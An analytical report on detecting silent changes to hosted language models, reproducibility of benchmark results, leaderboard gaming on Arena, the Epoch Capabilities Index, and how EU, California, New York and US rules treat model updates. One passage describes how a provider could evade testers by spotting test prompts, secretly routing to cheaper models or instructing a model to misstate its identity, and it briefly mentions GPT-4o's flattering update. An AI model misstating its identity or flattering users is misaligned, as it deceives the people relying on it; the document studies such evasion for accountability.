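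The size of the difference is a poor indicator of whether the model became better or worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between endpoints with the difference in their scores on a programming test and found only a moderate relationship, with one explaining about 39% of the variation in the other. Two versions of a Llama model, for example, were far apart although both scored below 10%, because one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

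Detecting a change does little to show whether it is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and, separately, on answers to harmful questions. Their test detected both changes within the first pass of training and raised the same alarm for each. Training a model to refuse requests for malware could therefore set off the same alarm as an update that accidentally makes it more willing to help with them. Telling these changes apart requires asking the model about malware, preferably in several ways, since a plain refusal shows only behaviour.

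A test can find no change even when something important has changed. A separate filter that blocks questions about biology, for example, would not affect the reply to "x". A test of an API can also miss changes to a chatbot built on the same model. Grok's faulty system prompts affected the chatbot on X, so a test of xAI's API would probably not have found them.

Cheap monitoring is still useful because it can show when to run expensive tests. A laboratory that can't afford weekly safety tests could send a few short prompts every hour and run the full tests only if an alarm persists.

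### How a test can fail

Hardware is the most common source of error. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch can affect how calculations are rounded. The next request may also go to a different type of chip. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two kinds of graphics processor, their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and model equality testing did so in 8% to 14%, although both tests were set to limit false alarms to 5%. To avoid such errors, Chauvin and colleagues counted a logprob change only when it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation. This threshold excludes most noise, but probably also some small real changes.

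A change is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester sending 15 independent requests would have had only an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. At the fault's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, the chance would have been 93%, but on average only two or three of the 15 answers would have come from a faulty server, and the tester might have mistaken those for noise.

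Many of the most capable models are also difficult to test this way. B3IT requires the first word a model produces, which for a reasoning model may be part of its hidden reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues therefore could not use it on two OpenAI models that Amazon hosts. They also tested only cheap endpoints, so B3IT's success rate may not apply to expensive flagship models.

Companies can make testing harder without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raised the cost of a testing method designed to request only one token. OpenAI kept the old minimum on its own API, so it was probably not trying to block testers.

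*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider could hide a change. It could recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the advertised model, use a cheaper model for a random share of requests, or stop returning logprobs. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because the provider can instruct it in the system prompt to give another name. Zhu and colleagues' test is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts, but they have not tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

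Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside secure hardware that can prove to customers which model produced an answer. Mathematical proofs could do the same, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, far too slow for a chatbot. Both approaches also need the provider's cooperation, which a company hiding a change has little reason to give.

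## Comparing capability over time when versions change and disappear

The tests in the previous section can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more capable. To find that out, testers compare scores on a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The comparison works only if they know which model produced each score and how they ran it.

### What a benchmark record needs

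A test record should start with the exact model name in the request and the version identifier in the response, since the two can differ, as they did for Gemini customers in May 2025. It should include the date, even for a fixed snapshot, because faulty servers can make an unchanged model's answers worse. It should also list the settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and any token or time limits, and give the full system prompt. A model that can search the web or run code may solve problems it couldn't solve alone, so the record should also name the tools and the software that connects them to the model.

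Evaluators also have to state how they handled refusals. When Claude Fable 5 refused a request, they could count it as a failure or let Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, so its score for Fable 5 partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

Even a time limit can distort a result. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits an earlier study by the same researchers, in which the testing software gave up on a model after a set time. Models that write out long reasoning can exceed this kind of limit, which makes whole families of them look unreachable. The study had drawn a conclusion about model families, but its evidence couldn't show whether the cause was a fault in a model, a timeout or a fault in the testing software. The models that had failed were no longer available by the time of the audit, so the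 researchers couldn't reproduce the failure.

Published studies often omit such details. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which covers software engineering research, only one in four studies discussed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

### When nobody can repeat the test

When a model name is an alias or redirects to another model, a repeated test can run normally but score a different model. For example, a test of gemini-flash-latest would have measured Gemini 3 Flash in April 2026 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in early June.

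Models can disappear soon after they are evaluated. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audits a study that named 15 models and took its measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, ten of those models were gone. They disappeared in two waves, the first on June 16, five days after the last measurement. The researchers still have the raw answers, so others can check their analysis, but nobody can run the study as designed.

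*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) notes that peer review and publication alone may use up a substantial part of a commercial model's supported life. Commercial APIs made up 77.7% of the language-model citations in the papers it covers, and OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the relevant mentions. OpenAI's retirement schedule therefore affects a large part of the medical literature on AI.

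In software engineering, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* identifies model retirement as the only obstacle to reproduction that came directly from using language models, and it affected only commercial models. The paper suggests including an open-source model in the comparison. That gives later researchers a control, though it doesn't preserve the commercial model's result. If the open model gets its old score again, the testing setup probably matches the original, and a different score for the commercial model more likely reflects a real change. Without a control, a change in the test can look like a change in the model, a problem OpenAI warns about with its system cards.

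### Ranking models by votes

Public rankings try to keep a continuous record as models come and go. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for games and sports. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

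$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Pairwise voting can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. This makes it useful for comparing old models with new ones, but it measures voters' preferences, which may not reflect what the models can do.

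### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights. A different version of the model ranked second on LMArena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Willison missed that phrase when he first reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and then corrected himself.

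Meta hadn't hidden this completely. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry's name, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was accurate. But the name didn't indicate that the downloadable model would perform differently. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

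LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta's score was misleading because it appeared in the launch announcement for a different model, not because the tested model was labelled experimental. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in first place, was also experimental at the time, but programmers could use it.

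### Choosing the best of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that LMArena's rules favoured a few large developers. They combined data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a smaller sample collected from the site between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

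Developers could test these variants privately and publish only the best result. This inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good, because each one's measured score includes some luck. If $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$ out of $N$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \ldots, \hat{\beta}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

If errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten identical variants will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 2.

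The two sides disagreed about how many points this adds. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and gave two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, and about 50 from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of spread for the variants' scores. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

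Luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and choosing the best of 50 variants would add roughly 14. Choosing the best of 20 would add 50 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 27, so voters would have to actually like some variants much more than others. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. That is reasonable if the developer then releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with its experimental Maverick.

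Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a developer who could choose which score to publish would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

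The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI.

Private testing also gives developers conversations to learn from. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model. The experiment still shows that successive versions can improve on one benchmark without becoming much more capable in general, though it doesn't show how much real voters would prefer the trained model.

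Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters, although its official list of retired models named only 47. Removing old models can break the chains of shared opponents that the scores depend on, and the remaining votes on an old model may reflect easier questions and weaker opponents.

### Invented names and the current rules

Developers test unreleased models on Arena under invented names. In spring 2024, for example, OpenAI tested GPT-4o there as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" before announcing it. Singh and colleagues suspect that such testing explains some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google's gemini-exp-1114 took first place on November 14, 2024, a ChatGPT model took it on November 20, and gemini-exp-1121 won it back the next day. The researchers consider it unlikely that one company could take first place twice in a week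 without testing several variants at once.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still allow developers to test models before release. Arena gives each unreleased model a unique label, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model first, and reports the result privately. If the model later becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. An early release can also appear on the leaderboard if the developer promises public access within two weeks and confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference.

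These rules address the main problem in the Llama 4 case, and new votes gradually remove the effect of luck on a score. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. It has not adopted two of the stronger proposals from Singh and colleagues, a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. The public therefore still can't see how many versions a developer tried or how the unpublished ones scored. A researcher who saves an answer from a model with an invented name may never learn which version wrote it.

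### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks have a short useful life because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

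$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A new model and an old one can then have comparable ratings even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models link their results.

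Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and rates other models relative to them. To be rated, a model needs at least four benchmark scores that are neither very low nor very high.

The index doesn't depend on voters' taste. The released version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. But developers can train for well-known benchmarks too, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra first overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led by three points on programming.

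### Whether small steps hide progress

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer kept to this pace with twelve equal monthly updates, each would add about 1.2 points.

The index can't reliably measure a step that small. In Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. That interval is nearly six points wide, equal to about five months of progress. If two models had intervals this wide and independent errors, their scores would have to differ by about four points for a tester to be fairly confident that one was better. The gap needed is probably somewhat smaller, because models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their errors.

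Single benchmarks have the same problem. On WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in the index, a difference of 1.2 index points near the middle of the range corresponds to about 2.3 percentage points. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, a yes-or-no test this insensitive would need about 7,200 questions per version. On ARC-AGI, where scores rise more steeply, the same difference corresponds to about six percentage points, and about 1,000 questions per version would be enough. Giving both versions the same questions would reduce these numbers.

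Actual updates are usually less frequent and larger than in this example, as OpenAI's main models show.

| Model | Release | ECI score | 90% interval | Change from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | None (fixed) | |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | +3.2 |
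| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | +2.4 |

Only GPT-5.2's interval lies entirely above its predecessor's, yet the total gain of 11 points in eleven months is far too large to be measurement error. People who compare each model only with the one before it therefore mostly miss the progress. Similarly, GPT-5 itself scored about 3 points above OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, but 24 above the original GPT-4. Someone who had used o3 could reasonably find GPT-5 a modest improvement, while Epoch AI found dramatic gains over GPT-4.

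The index can't settle disputes about individual updates either. Its estimates for Gemini 2.5 Pro are 144.6 for the March 2025 version, 143.0 for May's and 145.8 for June's, and their intervals overlap. The estimates are consistent with developers' complaints that the May redirect gave them a slightly weaker general model, but also with no change.

Older scores can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores when new results arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the September 1 data and 162 in Lee's comparison with Astra. That one-point difference equals about a month of progress, so researchers comparing two models should take both scores from the same edition of the index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models that academic studies test, used a frozen copy from April 2026 for this reason.

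Some updates never get a score. Epoch's September table has one entry each for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI had by then released two models under the first name and three versions under the second. The table also omits Google's gemini-exp-1114, gemini-exp-1121 and gemini-exp-1206.

### What frequent releases reveal

More frequent releases could also make progress easier to follow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that leaders have held it for a median of about seven weeks. During GPT-4's lead, outsiders had little evidence of how much better developers' unreleased models were becoming.

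Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 14 points a year, and each release is the best model it has. With one release a year, its public model would be seven points behind its internal one on average, and almost 14 behind just before the next launch. With monthly releases, the average gap would be about 0.6 points. Having more scores also makes the trend easier to estimate: four times as many scores, spread over the same period, would halve the uncertainty about its slope if their errors were independent.

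Useful data has grown less than the number of releases suggests. Epoch bases its recent trend on 13 record-setting models from a 21-month period, and its earlier trend on ten from nearly two years. A model sets a record by scoring higher than all its predecessors, so some probably qualified partly by luck, as the best of many variants on Arena probably does.

Models are also nearing the maximum scores on available tests, and more frequent releases don't help much if the tests can't tell the models apart. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would locate a model to within about 0.75 index points, while a score of 95% would locate it only to within 4. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are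 improving rapidly*, likewise concluded that public models' abilities in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The argument about the gap also assumes that developers release their best models. Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google released four Flash models in 2026 while its next Pro model was late. A company can update its cheaper models every few weeks and reveal little about its strongest one. Outsiders would need dated scores for unreleased models to tell whether the gap has narrowed, but developers seldom publish such scores.

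Some companies have begun to share other internal measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first large training run, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Developers can measure loss without releasing anything, and it helps them forecast how strong a model will be. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so it would miss much of the progress developers make through post-training between major versions.

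## Which changes count as a new model under the law

Developers choose which updates get a new version number, but laws on advanced AI set their own tests for which updates create new duties. Two such laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply as of December 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has no equivalent statute. It relies on an executive order from June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed in September, both formally voluntary.

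### How the EU counts models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers a year later, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance. Every developer must keep technical documentation up to date and publish a summary of its training data. A model with "systemic risk" also needs risk assessments, safeguards and incident reports. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold.

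Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large first training run and remains the same model through any changes its developer makes afterwards, before or after release. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are therefore one model in EU law if OpenAI built both from one such run, but two if it started a new run for the second, however similar they seem to users. Developers rarely publish which releases share a run, so outsiders mostly can't tell how many models a company has under the law.

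However, the duties last as long as the model does, so a developer must still meet them when it changes the model after release.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model that took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than $2 \times 10^{25}$. The law firm Orrick stresses in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that this threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, which could use far more computation on post-training and still have the same model.

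In the EU, a developer's duties start when it first places a model on the market, even if the model is labelled a preview. Placing a model on the market includes supplying it free of charge in the course of business. The Commission's examples include offering a model through an API and building it into a public chatbot. A free experimental release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 would count as placing a model on the market today. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer can give a model to outside evaluators first. A limited preview in which chosen partners use the model for their own work is harder to classify.

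### The European model report

The detailed rules for updates are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the tests and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must receive the report by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first.

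An update requires a new assessment if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier explanation no longer holds in some material way. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools or extra computation at the time of use, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before release. The company then sends the updated report to the AI Office within five business days.

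A signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will reach the market within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A company that releases models often could regularly use the exception for upcoming models, though the more capable model would then need its own assessment.

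To use the third exception, a company compares the model with a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The newer model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score meaningfully higher on a set of light tests. The company must also know of no other difference that could plausibly raise the risk. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it relied on July's tests for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference model provides a fixed baseline as long as the company doesn't keep replacing it with newer models.

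A similarly safe model doesn't need independent outside evaluators and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, may not need a public summary either. For other models, the regulator gets the full report, and the public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk. The EU has the most precise rules on updates, but customers may learn nothing from them about recent changes to a model.

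### "Substantially modified" in California

California's law is almost the reverse of the EU's, with public reports and a vague trigger. *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

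The basic report gives the model's release date, languages and types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of *catastrophic risk*, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that catastrophic risk means the risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A system card that contains the required information counts as the report.

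SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer has to publish a safety framework that includes its own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow its framework. This gives companies a reason to keep the test loose, because a precise test would be easier to enforce and a loose one would draw only criticism.

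The California Legislature could have used a better definition from another state law. As it notes in its digest of SB 53, that law requires developers to document their training data before each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. The law defines this as any new version or update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. Courts could look to this definition when interpreting SB 53, but they don't have to, since the two laws serve different purposes.

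A preview normally counts as deployment in California as well. Deploying a model there means making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that it releases experimental models to collect feedback, but that argument would be hard to make for a preview it charges for. Even an invitation-only programme like Project Glasswing would probably count as deployment, because its members used Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software.

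### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the Act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws now set a $10^{26}$ threshold and require a public report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer that publishes an adequate system card for California will already have done most of what New York requires.

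New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in enforcement. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Repeat violations in New York can cost up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For model updates, the most important difference may be that New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could probably use that power to define which modifications are substantial, which California leaves each developer to decide.

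Wiley also notes that the New York law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law in place of state ones, so the state rules may not last in their current form.

### The federal order and the September accord

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The access period therefore ends at the first limited preview, which may come well before the public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

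The order has no rule for updates, so it is unclear whether a developer should offer access again if another round of post-training makes a covered model better at finding security flaws. Doing so after every update would be awkward. Anthropic released a model every 23 days on average in 2026, so if each review took the full 30 days, the government would sometimes start examining one version before it had finished with the previous one.

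The framework might answer this, but the administration reportedly declined to publish it after finishing it in early August. In a letter of September 9, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates for AI policy asked the president to release it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

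People disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, though it accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its argument is persuasive for major launches, but there is much less evidence about routine updates, which companies kept releasing every few weeks throughout the autumn.

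President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the accord's four parts. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

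On December 3 the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

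The accord covers updates only indirectly. Its monitoring applies "during training and deployment", which should include a model that changes after release, but the accord does not require a test, a report or a delay for any update. One advantage for rolling releases is that findings from an audit of a company's controls can stay useful after the company replaces the model, whereas an audit of Gemini 4 Argon would have had about two months before Google moved customers off that model.

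### Three changes under the rules

The table shows how these rules apply to three hypothetical changes by a large developer that has signed the EU Code. In each example, the model is above the compute thresholds and poses cyber risks serious enough for the federal framework to apply.

| Change | EU | California, and New York from January | US federal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | No new report unless the prompt materially changes the model's risks | Probably no new report | No specific step |
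| A monthly post-training update | Same model; new assessment and updated report before release if the change is material | Public report at release only if the developer's criteria call the change substantial | No stated rule |
| A widely available experimental model from a new training run | Full assessment and report to the AI Office by release | Public report by the day of release | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before the first partners get it |

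Changing a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the result is hard to call a modified version of the model under the state laws. Under the EU Code, the effect of the change matters instead, so a new prompt could count if it removed an instruction that the developer had treated as a safeguard, or connected the model to new tools. But the Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The prompt behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 caused one of the most public failures of that year, but it fits none of these risks well.

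The monthly update is the hardest case, because the answer depends on a test result. Suppose the developer's automated tests show that the new version solves 12% of a set of hacking problems, up from 10%, and the developer considers 60% dangerous. The earlier explanation of why the risk is acceptable still holds, so the EU doesn't require the developer to update it immediately, and the developer can reasonably decide that the change isn't substantial in California. If the score had instead jumped to 55%, the margin that justified the release would be nearly gone. The developer would then have to complete a new assessment before releasing the update in Europe, and would find it difficult to defend disclosing nothing in California.

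A change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably pass under both laws, and might also pass under the companies' own frameworks. The drafters aimed at severe risks, so much of what goes wrong in ordinary updates falls outside the reporting duties.

The rules have changed most for experimental models. In 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and was accused only of breaking voluntary commitments. If it did the same now with a model above California's threshold, it would risk a penalty, and calling the model "experimental" would be a weak defence.

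### What compute thresholds miss

These conclusions all depend on the model being large enough. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California and New York would not count it as a frontier model at all.

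This gap includes some of the most capable models in the world. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used under $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts computation the same way, SB 53 did not require transparency reports for those models. The public lost little because Anthropic published system cards anyway, but it had to rely on the company's goodwill for documents that the law seemed to guarantee. Other developers may be in the same position, but few disclose their training computation.

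Updates make the threshold stranger still. The California and New York laws add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a first run takes $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and each monthly update adds $2 \times 10^{24}$. After $k$ updates the total is

$$C_k = 8 \times 10^{25} + k \times 2 \times 10^{24}$$

Once ten updates have brought a model's training total to exactly $10^{26}$ operations, the eleventh makes it a frontier model, even if that update only shortens the model's answers. A developer that learned to train three times more efficiently could replace a model that took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations with an equally capable one that took $8 \times 10^{25}$, and the replacement would fall outside the law.

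Legislators had good reasons to use compute anyway. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know early which rules will apply, whereas a capability test can be run only once the model exists. Compute is also harder to argue about than a judgement that a model is dangerous. A compute threshold still works fairly well as a first filter for deciding which companies need a safety framework, but it works badly for deciding which updates deserve attention.

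The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities and reach. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The federal order avoids the problem by testing for cyber capability directly. That could suit updates well because the government could repeat the test, but it covers only one kind of danger and outsiders can't see the threshold.

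### Whether reporting slows safety fixes

Developers object that frequent reporting could make their products less safe. A rule requiring a report before every change would have delayed OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o in April 2025, leaving the flattering version in use while staff wrote the report. During the drafting of the EU Code, industry commenters also argued that fixed six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. They asked instead to provide updates when a model's risk changed substantially.

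The drafters accepted much of this. They described the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as refining their approach to proportionality. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped numerical performance indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The number of commitments for developers of models with systemic risk fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final safety chapter. California's lawmakers also retreated from an earlier bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits that bill's annual outside audits and 72-hour incident reports.

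The objection is therefore weak against the rules actually adopted, though it would be strong against a stricter one. A signatory of the EU Code can immediately release a repair that makes a model safer, because the repair doesn't undermine the explanation of why the model's risks are acceptable. Restoring an old version is easier still, because the company has already assessed it. In California, even a substantial modification needs only a report published at the same time as the release, and the report can be an addendum to an existing system card.

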